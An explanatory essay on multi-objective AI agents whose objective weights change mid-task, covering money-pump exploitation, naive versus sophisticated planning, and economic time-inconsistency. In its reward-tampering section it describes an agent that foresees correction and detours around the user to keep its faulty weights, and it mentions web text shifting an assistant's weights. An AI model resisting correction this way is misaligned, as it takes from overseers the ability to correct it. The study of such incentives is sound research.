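# Agents whose objective weights change mid-task, and whether they can be exploited by a sequence of offers

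## Objectives, weights, and agents that take weights as input

Many AI systems pursue several objectives at once, and some take the relative importance of those objectives as an input that a user can change. Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to check two hundred supplier contracts thoroughly for unusual clauses. The assistant subscribes to a slow, careful document service and reads each contract in full. Halfway through, the user writes that speed now matters more than thoroughness, so the assistant pays a small fee to swap the careful service for a fast one and starts to skim. In the evening the user asks for thoroughness again, and the assistant pays a second fee to switch back. Each swap made sense under the instructions at the time, but the assistant has paid two fees to end up with the service it started with.

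Two questions follow. Can someone exploit such an agent's changes of weights by choosing which offers to make and when? And would pressure from competitors or from the training process push such agents towards one fixed weighting?

### The weighted sum

The standard formal setting is a multi-objective decision process. At each step the process is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the process moves to a new state. Where an ordinary decision process pays out one reward, this one pays out a reward for each objective, which makes a list $r(s,a) = (r_1, \dots, r_K)$. The weight vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$, which much of the literature calls a preference vector, holds non-negative numbers that sum to one, and it turns the list into a single score:

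$$w \cdot r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

An ordinary policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. A weight-conditioned agent has a policy $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ that also takes the weights as input, so one trained system covers every tradeoff. An episode is one task or conversation from start to end, and it usually contains many decisions.

In a made-up example, reading a contract in full earns 9 for thoroughness and 2 for speed, while skimming it earns 5 and 8. If *w* is the weight on thoroughness and 1 − *w* the weight on speed, full reading scores 7*w* + 2 and skimming scores 8 − 3*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 0.6. At 0.8 full reading wins by 7.6 to 5.6, and at 0.3 skimming wins by 7.1 to 4.1, though the contracts and rewards are the same. A small change in *w* can reverse the agent's choice if it crosses 0.6, as a move from 0.61 to 0.59 does, while a larger move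 from 0.7 to 1.0 leaves the choice unchanged.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small agent of this type, whose network takes the state and the weight on wood as inputs, on a toy problem about a fisherman. At each of 200 steps, the fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, with an even chance of getting one item. However he divides his time, he can expect about 100 items. Under the plain weighted sum, he therefore does best by gathering only wood whenever its weight is above one half. At a weight of 0.7, 100 pieces of wood score 70, while 70 pieces of wood and 30 fish score 58. The researchers wanted the mixed haul, in proportion to the weights, so they added a penalty that grows as the rewards stray from the weight vector. In their system the weights are partly a target for the final mix.

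That difference matters for trades. Under the plain sum, weights of 0.7 on wood and 0.3 on fish make one piece of wood worth 7/3 of a fish, and the agent should accept any swap that beats that rate. The arguments about exploitation apply most directly to agents that score outcomes this way.

### How language models receive their weights

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which uses this setup, separate reward models score the finished response on helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and the user's weights combine the scores. The weights can enter in at least three places.

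The simplest place to put the weights is the prompt. He and colleagues put a tag and a number for each objective ahead of the user's question and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with reinforcement learning. Each training step draws a batch of questions and pairs each question with one weight vector from a preset list of eleven, running from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of a tenth. The model writes its whole response under that vector before the reward models score it, so the weights never change within a response during training. He and colleagues also tried weights that were not on the training list and saw no obvious loss of quality. Those weights also stayed constant throughout each response, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would handle weights that change partway through.

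MAVIS leaves the language model alone and applies the weights during decoding, the stage at which the system picks each token. Carleton and colleagues train one small value model per objective, which estimates how well the finished response will score on that objective given the text so far. Then, for each of the most probable next tokens, the system adjusts the base model's probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s, w) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta} \sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a)\Big)$$

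Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $Q_k$ is the estimate for objective *k* if token *a* comes next, and $\eta$ controls how close the result stays to the base model. Each value model learns its objective separately, so no objective weights are sampled during training. The user sets the weights when using the model, and the same vector applies to every token of the response.

A third method mixes trained components. LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras (2026) describe in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keeps the base model frozen and adds one low-rank adapter per objective. An adapter of this kind is a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a layer of the network. The weights set how much of each adapter goes into the layer:

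$$W(w) = W_0 + \tfrac{\alpha}{r} \sum_k w_k B_k A_k$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen layer, $B_k A_k$ is the adapter for objective *k*, and $\alpha/r$ is a constant scale. In training, one weight vector governs all 64 responses that feed an update, and the next update may use another. Within any single response it is again constant.

One of their test prompts is a request for popular manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declines and offers ethical strategies. At equal weights, it explains how sellers use scarcity and warns against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it describes how an inflated "original price" makes a discount look generous. This real system shows the same flip as the contracts example, but less cleanly. The three answers score 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 for harmlessness, so the score rises again when the weight on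 harmlessness is zero.

How strongly behaviour responds to the weights varies a good deal between methods. A paper by He and colleagues reports a perfect rank correlation between the weights in the prompt and the balance of rewards in the output. Carleton and colleagues trained a different prompt-conditioned model and found "far worse steerability" than with MAVIS. These findings are probably compatible, because a rank correlation measures only whether the outputs fall in the right order, and a model can get the order right while its outputs barely change. Karouzos and Aletras measured the size of the change on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sweeping the weights from one end to the other changed the mean helpfulness score by 1.93 points for LambdaMix and by 0.30 for a model with the weights in its prompt. An agent whose behaviour barely changes also has less to lose from a change of weights,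 since its choices before and after will mostly agree.

Two further methods relax the assumption that a user sets the weights once and they stay fixed. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to infer a weight vector from each prompt. The network learns from responses that people preferred, on the theory that the scores of a preferred response reveal the right balance for that kind of prompt. The weights stay constant within a response, but consecutive prompts can receive different weights without anyone requesting a change.

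Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) go further in *MATO*, a method that needs no training and recomputes the weights at every token. It keeps a running estimate $\hat R_k$ of how well the text so far serves each objective, and sets

$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{init}} \exp(-\hat R_k / \tau)$$

where $w^{\text{init}}$ is the user's starting vector. Objectives that the text has already served lose weight and neglected ones gain it. If two objectives start level, and the estimates reach 2 and 1 with $\tau$ = 1, the weights become about 0.27 and 0.73. A large $\tau$ holds them near the user's values. Among the methods here, MATO is the only one in which the weights move during a response by design.

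### Two channels of change

An agent's weights can change mid-task through an explicit instruction, such as when a user says that speed now comes first or an operator moves a slider. The change happens at a definite moment, and both the old and new values are recorded. How cleanly the agent adopts the new weights depends on where they are stored. In MAVIS, the operator replaces some numbers in a formula, and the next token reflects the new ones because the value models never depended on the weights. The switch is harder for a model that reads its weights from the prompt, because the old numbers are still in its context when the new ones arrive. The training procedure that He and colleagues describe includes no such case, so it doesn't directly train the model to let later numbers override earlier ones.

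The other channel is an unannounced shift. Nobody edits the weights, but as documents, tool outputs and earlier replies accumulate in the context, the agent's choices come to fit a different weight vector. Researchers have measured drift of roughly this sort in language model agents. It could plausibly happen to a model with weights in its prompt, where the numbers are a few tokens among many thousands. Keeping the weights outside the text only partly protects against this. In the MAVIS formula, both the base model's probabilities and the value estimates depend on *s*, which includes everything written so far, so a constant *w* does not guarantee a constant tradeoff in behaviour.

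MATO falls somewhere between these. The accumulated text changes the weights, but through a published rule anchored to the user's own numbers, so anyone who has the text can work out the current weights. Ordinary drift has no such rule. This matters for exploitation in two ways. An agent can plan around a change it can predict. And if text in the context can change the weights, a party that writes some of that text, say on a web page the agent reads, may be able to cause the change and then make the offer that profits from it.

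### Cycles, reversals and money pumps

Philosophers and economists have studied exploitation by sequences of offers for decades, mostly in agents whose preferences are cyclic rather than changing. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays much more. He prefers B to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. He starts with A, and the dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, for $20 each. He ends up with A again but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

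This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together leave the agent with what it could have kept for free, minus fees. The professor judges each offer alone. Foresight would save him from this particular sequence, because if he knew the third trade was coming, he would take C and refuse to go on. But Gustafsson gives a rearranged version that exploits an agent who looks ahead. Applied to the contracts, the dean announces all the offers at the outset. The professor may pay $20 now and keep A. If he declines, he may take B. If he declines that too, he chooses between C and A. Reasoning backwards, he sees that he would choose C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A less $20, and he prefers A to B by more than $20. He therefore pays for the contract he already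 held, although he could have kept it for free by declining the first offer, refusing B, and then choosing A.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum under fixed weights cannot have cyclic preferences like these, because the sum gives every option a number and ranking options by number cannot produce a cycle. For example, if contracts A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for prestige and 1, 2 and 3 for pay, with weight *w* on prestige and 1 − *w* on pay, their totals are 1 + 2*w*, 2 and 3 − 2*w*. The agent ranks them A, B, C when *w* is above one half and C, B, A when it is below.

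If the weight changes, the professor can lose money even though his preferences never contain a cycle. At *w* = 0.3 he pays $20 to swap A for C. An hour later *w* is 0.7, and he pays $20 to swap C for A, so he is back where he started with $40 less. A cycle involves three options in a single set of preferences, whereas this reversal involves only two options, ranked differently at two times. A tester who questions an agent at only one time can therefore find a cycle but not a reversal, however thorough the questioning.

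The two faults differ in dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if what it now prefers for a later choice is what it will prefer when that choice arrives. The professor with cyclic preferences can meet this condition, since he wants the same things all afternoon, and still lose money. The professor with changing weights violates it, because at *w* = 0.3 he would have wanted his later self to keep C. Gustafsson deliberately excludes this second case from his argument. The preferences in his examples are "held constant throughout", so his conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational does not carry over to changing weights without further argument.

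A change of weights is also not enough by itself to produce a dominated outcome, which is one that is worse than another available outcome under every weighting of the objectives. The usual technical definition, which He and colleagues also give, is slightly looser. It requires the better outcome to be at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The two definitions agree as long as every objective keeps some positive weight. The professor who ends with A less $40 has a dominated outcome, because keeping A would have given him the same prestige and more money. His loss comes from the fee, which he paid twice for moves that cancel out. The fisherman whose weight on wood falls from 0.7 to 0.3 after a hundred steps comes home with about fifty pieces of wood and fifty fish. That scores 50 under either weighting, while sticking to wood would have scored 70 under his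 original one. He has done badly by the standard he started with, but his outcome is not dominated, because no other haul within his reach has more of one thing without less of the other.

For such a loss to prove irrationality, Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Announcing the offers ahead of time meets this requirement, but an agent whose weights change also needs to know what its weights will be when each offer arrives. If the other party foresees a drift in context that the agent does not, the agent still loses money, but the loss may not show that its preferences are irrational.

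## What the agent assumes about its own future weights

Weight-conditioned agents usually do not forecast their own weights. They are trained as if the current weights will last until the task ends. This assumption goes back to the work that introduced such agents to deep reinforcement learning, and it appears in the equation used to train the network.

### The conditioned network

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that must keep working while the importance of their objectives changes. Natarajan and Tadepalli posed this "dynamic weights" problem in 2005 and solved it for environments small enough to store every state in a table. Abels and colleagues wanted a method that could work from images.

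Their main test environment is a game called Minecart. A cart leaves its base, drives to one of five mines, fills up with two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The reward depends on three quantities, the amount sold of each ore and the fuel burned, and the weights act as the day's prices for them. Under the default settings, the possible weight vectors fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. In one region, the cart should drive fast to a mine that yields only the first ore. In another, fuel is so expensive that the cart should collect nothing.

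The conditioned network, as they call it, takes images of the game and the current weight vector as inputs. For each action it outputs a list of estimates, one per objective:

$$Q(s,a;w) = (Q_1, \dots, Q_K)$$

Each number in $Q(s,a;w)$ estimates the discounted total of one reward that the agent will collect if it takes action *a* now and then acts as well as it can under *w*. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $w \cdot Q(s,a;w)$, but during training it sometimes takes a random one to explore. The weights therefore determine both which future behaviour the estimates describe, because they are an input to $Q$, and how much that behaviour is worth, because they multiply the estimates in the final sum.

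The agent saves each experience as a state, an action, the rewards and the next state, and it trains on samples of these. For a sampled experience and a weight vector *w*, it moves its estimate towards the target

$$y_w = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*; w), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \; w \cdot Q(s', a'; w)$$

where *s'* is the next state and $\gamma$, which is 0.98 in Minecart, discounts later rewards. The agent does this twice for every sample, once with the current weight vector and once with a random vector from its past. Training on the current vector helps it adapt quickly to new prices. Training on a past one keeps the network from forgetting how to act under old prices, in case they return.

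### Today's weights in tomorrow's value

The target uses the same *w* for the present step, for choosing the next action, and for estimating the value of every step after that. The agent therefore computes future value as if today's weights will persist.

Training on past weight vectors doesn't change the agent's assumption that its current weights will last. The network learns what will happen if the old weights last and what will happen if the new ones do, but nothing about switching between them. The saved experiences don't record which weights were in force at the time.

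This makes the conditioned network a naive agent, meaning one that plans ahead as if its present weights will last. It values later rewards, so it will burn fuel now to reach ore that it sells much later. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would remove future rewards from the target and make the agent myopic, judging each choice only by its immediate reward.

The naive assumption can lower the agent's score. Suppose the weights on the two ores are 0.8 and 0.2, and ignore fuel. The cart holds 1.5 units. One mine yields only the first ore, and another yields both in equal amounts. A full load from the first mine scores 1.2 and a mixed load scores 0.75, so the agent drives to the first mine. If the two weights swap while the cart is on its way home, its load scores only 0.3, whereas a mixed load would still have scored 0.75. If the probability of a swap is *p*, the single-ore load has an expected score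 of 1.2 − 0.9*p*, which is below 0.75 when *p* exceeds one half. An agent that maximized its expected score under the weights on arrival would then take the mixed load. The conditioned network cannot do this, because *p* is in neither its inputs nor its target.

### The two tests and their results

Abels and colleagues tested two patterns of change. In the sparse pattern, they drew a completely new weight vector every 50,000 steps in Minecart, and every 5,000 steps in a simpler submarine game that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In the regular pattern, the weights moved in a straight line towards a random target over ten episodes, then towards another.

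Regret is the gap between the best possible score for a weight vector and the score the agent achieved. The figures below are average regret per episode in Minecart over the last 250,000 steps. All four agents had an extra memory that kept old experiences with varied outcomes.

| Agent | Sparse changes | Regular changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network without a weight input, trained on the current weights | 0.207 | 0.319 |
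| A growing set of networks, each trained for one weight vector | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current and past weights | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.088 | 0.071 |

The conditioned network came close to the best possible score under both patterns. When changes were rare, the set of separate networks learned more slowly but eventually did equally well. It failed when changes were frequent because no network had time to finish learning. Under regular changes, the network without a weight input settled on a single policy and applied it whatever the weights were. In the submarine game, the conditioned network again had the lowest regret.

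These are good results for adapting to new weights, but they give little evidence of how much the agent loses by assuming that weights last. Under the regular pattern, the weights move only about a tenth of the way to their target in one episode, so the assumption is nearly true for any single trip. Each episode also starts afresh at the base, so a choice made under old prices rarely constrains the agent under new ones. The regret formula uses only one weight vector per episode and compares the agent with a policy that is optimal if that vector never changes, which is the same assumption the agent makes. If the formula used the weights from the start of the trip, a cart could lose most of its load's value to a price swap on the way home and still show no regret.

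Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the weights stay fixed. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) concentrates on the case where nobody knows the user's preferences during training, so the system learns a range of policies and the user picks one afterwards. Because the user picks only once, the question of later weights doesn't arise. The methods of He and colleagues and of Karouzos and Aletras make the same assumption for text, because in training the reward for an early token always comes from a response generated under a single set of weights.

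### Scoring the future by later weights or by present ones

An agent that does allow for a change of weights has to decide which weights should score the steps after the change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the alternatives while studying a different problem, which is how to stop an agent from interfering with its own reward function. They write $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of the reward function in force at time *t*, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives to state $S_t$. At time *k*, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected value of

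$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

up to the final step *m*. Each future step counts by the reward function that will be in force when it arrives. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, scores every future step by the reward function in force now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

For an agent with a weight vector, the later-weights sum adds up $w_t \cdot r_t$, and the present-weights sum adds up $w_k \cdot r_t$. The cart that hedges against a price swap uses later weights. A cart using present weights would fetch a full load of the first ore even if it knew a swap was coming, because it would keep valuing that ore at 0.8.

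Scoring by later weights has a serious drawback if the agent can influence them. In the contracts example, a full reading scores 7.6 when the weight on thoroughness is 0.8, and the same work scores 9 when the weight is 1. An assistant that maximised its score under later weights would gain by persuading the user to stop caring about speed, without checking any more clauses. Scoring by present weights removes this gain, because the same work keeps the same score even if the weights change.

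At time *k* a present-reward agent scores everything by $w_k$, but at time *k* + 1 it will score everything by $w_{k+1}$ and choose accordingly. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of present-reward agent, using TI to stand for time-inconsistency. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present objective will control all its later actions, while a "TI-considering" agent predicts what it will do once its objective is different. The conditioned network of Abels and colleagues is TI-ignoring, since its target uses the present *w* both to predict later actions and to score them.

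A small change to the target would give the other kind:

$$y_w = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*; w'), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \; w' \cdot Q(s', a'; w')$$

where *w'* is the weight vector in force at the next step. The estimates then describe what the agent will really collect, given how its later weights will make it act, and the agent still multiplies them by its present weights to choose. The method relies on the network producing a separate estimate for each objective. If it produced a single score, later weights would already be mixed into the number and the agent could not rescore it. Training would also need a record of each change of weights, and the inputs would have to contain enough information to predict the next one.

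### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate these agents with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

which is a weighted sum of two objectives, except that a weight may be −1 as well as +1. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. One tile on the grid represents the user. When the agent walks over it, the weights change to their intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. On two other tiles, the agent can flip the weights itself.

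An ordinary agent, which scores each step by the weights at that time, sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. The present-reward agent that accounts for weight changes avoids the user and the weight tiles and gathers rocks. The present-reward agent that ignores weight changes doesn't try to avoid the user and never touches the weight tiles. It ends up gathering diamonds, as the user intended.

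An example with invented numbers shows where the two present-reward agents behave differently. Suppose twenty steps remain and the weights are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The direct route crosses the user's tile and lets the agent have one object in the goal area for the last twelve steps. A detour around the user reduces this to eight steps.

The agent that ignores change expects to deliver a rock by either route, so it values the direct route at 12 and the detour at 8. It takes the direct route, walks over the user's tile, and delivers a diamond under its corrected weights. The agent that takes change into account predicts that it would deliver a diamond if it took the direct route. By its present weights, that route is worth −12, because the diamond would sit in the goal area for twelve steps, while the detour is worth +8, so it goes around the user. Both agents started with the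 same weights and the same formula, and differed only in their predictions of their own later behaviour.

The second agent would gain 20 points by preventing the change, going from −12 to +8. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, that an agent will try to preserve its goals so that its future actions continue to serve them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the agent taking its own change of goals into account. An agent that ignores the change has no incentive to prevent it, because it plans as if the later weights will not affect its actions.

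The agent has an incentive to resist only changes that would alter its behaviour. In Minecart, an agent that took change into account would have no reason to resist a price movement within one of the seven regions, because the best policy is the same throughout each region, but it might burn fuel to stop the weights crossing into another. An agent can also resist without tampering with anything. The agent on the grid takes a longer route on which the correction never reaches it. Similarly, an assistant that expects new instructions soon could sign a contract that it cannot cancel.

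The agent that ignores change accepts correction, but it sometimes has to undo its own work. If the correction arrives late, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. It is then like the assistant that paid twice to switch document services. The effort isn't entirely wasted, because the rocks earn reward while the old weights hold, but an agent that expected the correction might have left them alone.

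Everitt and colleagues derive these incentives mathematically, under assumptions that a real agent may violate:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A seller who can read an assistant's weights and set prices to match would break this assumption, and the agent might then want different weights in order to get better offers.
- **The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.** A user who suddenly asks for speed may also be revealing that a deadline has moved.
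- **Rewards depend on the state of the world alone.** An objective such as "the assistant should continue to care about safety" would break this, because it gives value to the later weights themselves.

All three are needed for the claim that, if an agent takes change into account, its only incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it. Only the first and last are needed for the claim that an agent which doesn't take change into account has no incentive to influence its reward function. That agent plans as if it will never observe the later reward functions, so it cannot plan to learn from them.

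Neither agent is safer in every setting. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They also suggest that the learning algorithm may influence which kind of agent results. If a stranger's web page can shift an assistant's weights, it seems useful for the assistant to guard them, but an assistant that does so would also evade its user's attempts to change them.

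### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Economists had described both agents half a century earlier, in people. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time. At date $\tau$ this person maximises

$$\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt$$

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming *C*(*t*) at date *t*, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. This too is a weighted sum, with dates in place of objectives, and the weights move as time passes. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, calls it the first formal treatment of changing utility.

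Suppose a person gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4. In 1956, the person gives 1957 and 1958 nearly equal weight and plans to spend almost evenly across them. When 1957 arrives, the weights on those two years are 1 and 0.5, and the person wants to spend much more in 1957. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the person would still want to follow the 1956 plan in 1957, because the ratio between the two years would stay at two to one. Strotz proved that, when weights depend only on distance in time, a constant discount rate is the only pattern under which the person always wants to keep to the plan.

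Strotz calls a person who fails to notice the problem a spendthrift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes such a person, who sincerely plans to save for retirement, prefers one more small indulgence whenever a chance to save comes near, and then makes the same plan again. Economists now call such choosers naive, and Everitt and colleagues' agent that ignores change is naive in the same sense.

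According to Strotz, someone who does see the problem has two remedies. They can restrict their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although earlier payment would have let him earn interest. If they can't restrict their choices, they can rule out every plan they would later abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz calls consistent planning. An agent that predicts its later choices and plans around them is called sophisticated. The agent that walks around the user is sophisticated, and its detour restricts its own later choices.

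Peter Hammond gave the standard example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A potential addict is deciding whether to try a drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last choice is to become addicted. But once he has started, his tastes will change and he will prefer to carry on.

To express the example in weights, suppose never starting scores 0 for pleasure and 10 for health, trying and then stopping scores 5 and 8, and addiction scores 9 and 1. Pleasure has a weight of 0.4 before he starts and 0.8 afterwards.

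| Outcome | Score before starting | Score after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Try, then stop | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Become addicted | 4.2 | 7.4 |

A naive chooser compares starting and then stopping (6.8) with abstaining (6.0), so he starts, intending to stop. When the time comes to stop, his new weights favour carrying on by 7.4 to 5.6, and he ends with the outcome he had ranked last. That outcome is not dominated, since no other option offers as much pleasure, but by his original weights it is worth 1.8 less than abstaining. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he would not stop, so he compares abstaining (6.0) with carrying on (4.2) and never starts.

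The sophisticated chooser would also give up as much as 0.8 points for a guarantee that he will stop, because the guarantee would raise his best achievable score from 6.0 to 6.8. This is again the incentive to preserve one's weights. The naive chooser would give up nothing for it, since he already expects to stop.

A tester may be able to tell whether an agent expects its weights to change by seeing which options it chooses to keep. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows how to infer what people expect of their later selves from such choices. Someone who prefers having only option X to having both X and Y does not expect to choose X when Y is available. A tester could offer an AI agent a similar choice, such as disabling the fast document service for the rest of the job for a small fee. If an agent that currently favours thoroughness accepts,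 it probably expects that it would otherwise switch to the fast service. If it refuses, it may be naive, or it may correctly expect its weights to stay the same, so the tester would also have to watch what it does later.

Accepting the offer does not prove that an agent's weights will change. Gul and Pesendorfer favour the explanation that the person's preferences stay the same, but a temptation is too hard to resist while it is available. An agent may also refuse the offer in order to keep its options open. Strotz thought that people commit themselves in advance less often than his theory predicts because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so will pay for flexibility. An assistant unsure of what its user will want by the evening has the same reason to avoid contracts it cannot cancel.

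Naive and sophisticated choosers sometimes behave the same way. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which both choose the same consumption plan, which someone with constant tastes could also have chosen. Under these conditions the chooser never revises the plan, which reduces the danger of exploitation even though the chooser's tastes change.

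Where the two do differ, foresight does not always lead to the best outcome. In the addiction example, the sophisticated chooser abstains because he correctly predicts that he would not stop once he had tried the drug. Yet trying it and stopping would have scored higher than abstaining, both by his present weights (6.8 against 6.0) and by the weights he would have had after starting (5.6 against 2.0). A resolute agent, which keeps to its plan even after its weights change, could reach that outcome. Shefrin reports a general result of this kind for people who discount the near future most steeply. Their consistent plan is inefficient, meaning that some other plan ranks higher under every utility function they hold over their lifetime.

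## How a sequence of offers exploits a change of weights

A naive agent, which plans as if its present weights will last, can lose money on two trades that each look good when it makes them. Suppose it can hold either X, which scores (10, 0) on its first and second objectives, or Y, which scores (0, 10). Each unit of money adds 1 to the agent's total score, whatever the weights. Over three periods, the weight on the first objective is 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8 again, and the two weights always sum to 1. Assume for now that only what the agent holds at the end counts.

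The agent starts with X, which scores 8 in the first period, while Y scores 2. In the second period the scores swap. A trader offers Y in exchange for X and a fee of 1, and the agent accepts because it expects to finish with 7 instead of 2. In the third period X is worth 8 again, and the trader offers it back in exchange for Y and another fee of 1. The agent accepts because keeping Y would leave it with 1, while buying X back leaves it with 6. It finishes with X after paying 2 in fees, but would have finished with X and paid nothing if it had refused both offers. The outcome is worth 2 less than X under any weights, so it is dominated by refusing both offers.

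### The most that a round trip can cost

The trader could have charged much more. Each swap raises the agent's score by 6 at the weights of the moment, so the agent would accept any fee below 6. For the general case, let *x* and *y* be the scores of the two holdings, *w* the weight vector under which the agent prefers *x*, and *w'* the one under which it prefers *y*. The agent accepts the outward swap at a fee $f_1$ and the return swap at a fee $f_2$ if

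$$f_1 < w' \cdot (y - x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_2 < w \cdot (x - y)$$

Adding these gives the limit on the whole trip:

$$f_1 + f_2 < (w' - w) \cdot (y - x)$$

In the example, $w' - w$ is (−0.6, 0.6) and $y - x$ is (−10, 10), so the limit is 12. The limit depends on how far the weights move and how much the two holdings differ. If X scored (6, 5) and Y scored (5, 6), the limit for the same change in weights would be only 1.2. The limit also assumes that the weight on money stays constant. If the user had said in the second period that cost mattered half as much as before, the agent would have paid up to 12 for the first swap alone.

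A trader who only charges fees can profit only if the agent's ranking reverses, because the agent won't pay for something it likes less. But a trader who is also willing to pay the agent can profit from a smaller change. Suppose the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then returns. At 0.6, X scores 6 and Y scores 4, so the agent still prefers X, but by 2 instead of 6. The trader offers Y plus 2.10 in cash for X, and the agent accepts. Once the weight is back at 0.8, the trader sells X back for Y plus 5.90. The agent has lost 3.80, just under the formula's limit of 4. A tester who checked only which item the agent preferred would have missed the problem, because the agent preferred X throughout.

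Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, describes the exploitation of inconsistent people in much the same way. A competitor buys something from a person when she comes to value it less and sells it back when she values it more.

Economists have found a sum of the same form in shopping data. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example in which a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. When the prices are 2 and 1, the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second. A trader who knows these plans can sell the consumer the chosen bundle in each period and buy the other bundle, which is cheaper at that period's prices. The trader earns 1 in each period and ends with the same stock as at the start.

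Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can extract in this way equals the least value the consumer could have wasted under any fixed utility function. The same holds for X and Y. Suppose the agent pays close to 6 for each swap, and an observer assumes that it always values X at a fixed amount *d* more than Y. If *d* lies between −6 and 6, the observer must conclude that the agent wasted 6 + *d* when it bought Y and 6 − *d* when it bought X back. These add up to 12 whatever *d* is, and the total is larger if *d* lies outside that range, so the agent wasted value under every fixed valuation.

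The size of the loss hardly matters to the philosophical argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson holds that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough. Someone who deploys an agent with a budget presumably cares more whether it loses 2 or 12.

### When the value arrives

The conclusion changes if the agent earns its score every period instead of once at the end. The table shows each period's score under the weights in force at the time, minus any fee paid.

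| Period | Weight on first objective | Keep X throughout | Switch to Y and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 18 | 22 |

The trades are the same as before, but this time the agent gets something for its fees, because it holds Y in the one period when it values Y highly. Its outcome is not dominated, even if we judge all three periods by a single set of weights. It collects 20 on the first objective and 10 on the second, minus 2 in fees, while an agent that keeps X collects 30 and 0. Switching is better under any fixed weight below 0.4 on the first objective.

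The trader can still overcharge. Having Y in the second period adds 6 to the total, so switching is worthwhile only if the two fees total less than 6. An agent that looked only at the current period would pay nearly 6 each time and finish with about 12, when it could have had 18. A naive agent, which plans ahead but with the wrong weights, can do even worse. In the second period it expects to want Y for two periods, so it would pay nearly 12 for the swap. A period later it would pay nearly 6 to reverse it, leaving a total of about 6.

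Whether a round trip is a loss therefore depends on what the agent's preferences are about. A reply in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong discussion of money pumps in general, suggests that an agent may care about whole courses of events, such as staying in one state indefinitely or passing through one state on the way to another, rather than about states at a single time. An argument that relies on real exploitation then has to assume something about which of these the agent cares about.

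Both cases occur among AI agents. The language models described earlier earn a score only for a finished response, so they gain nothing by changing direction halfway through and later changing back. An assistant that answers customers all day earns something each hour, and if its manager wants speed in the morning and care in the afternoon, it may be right to give something up to switch twice.

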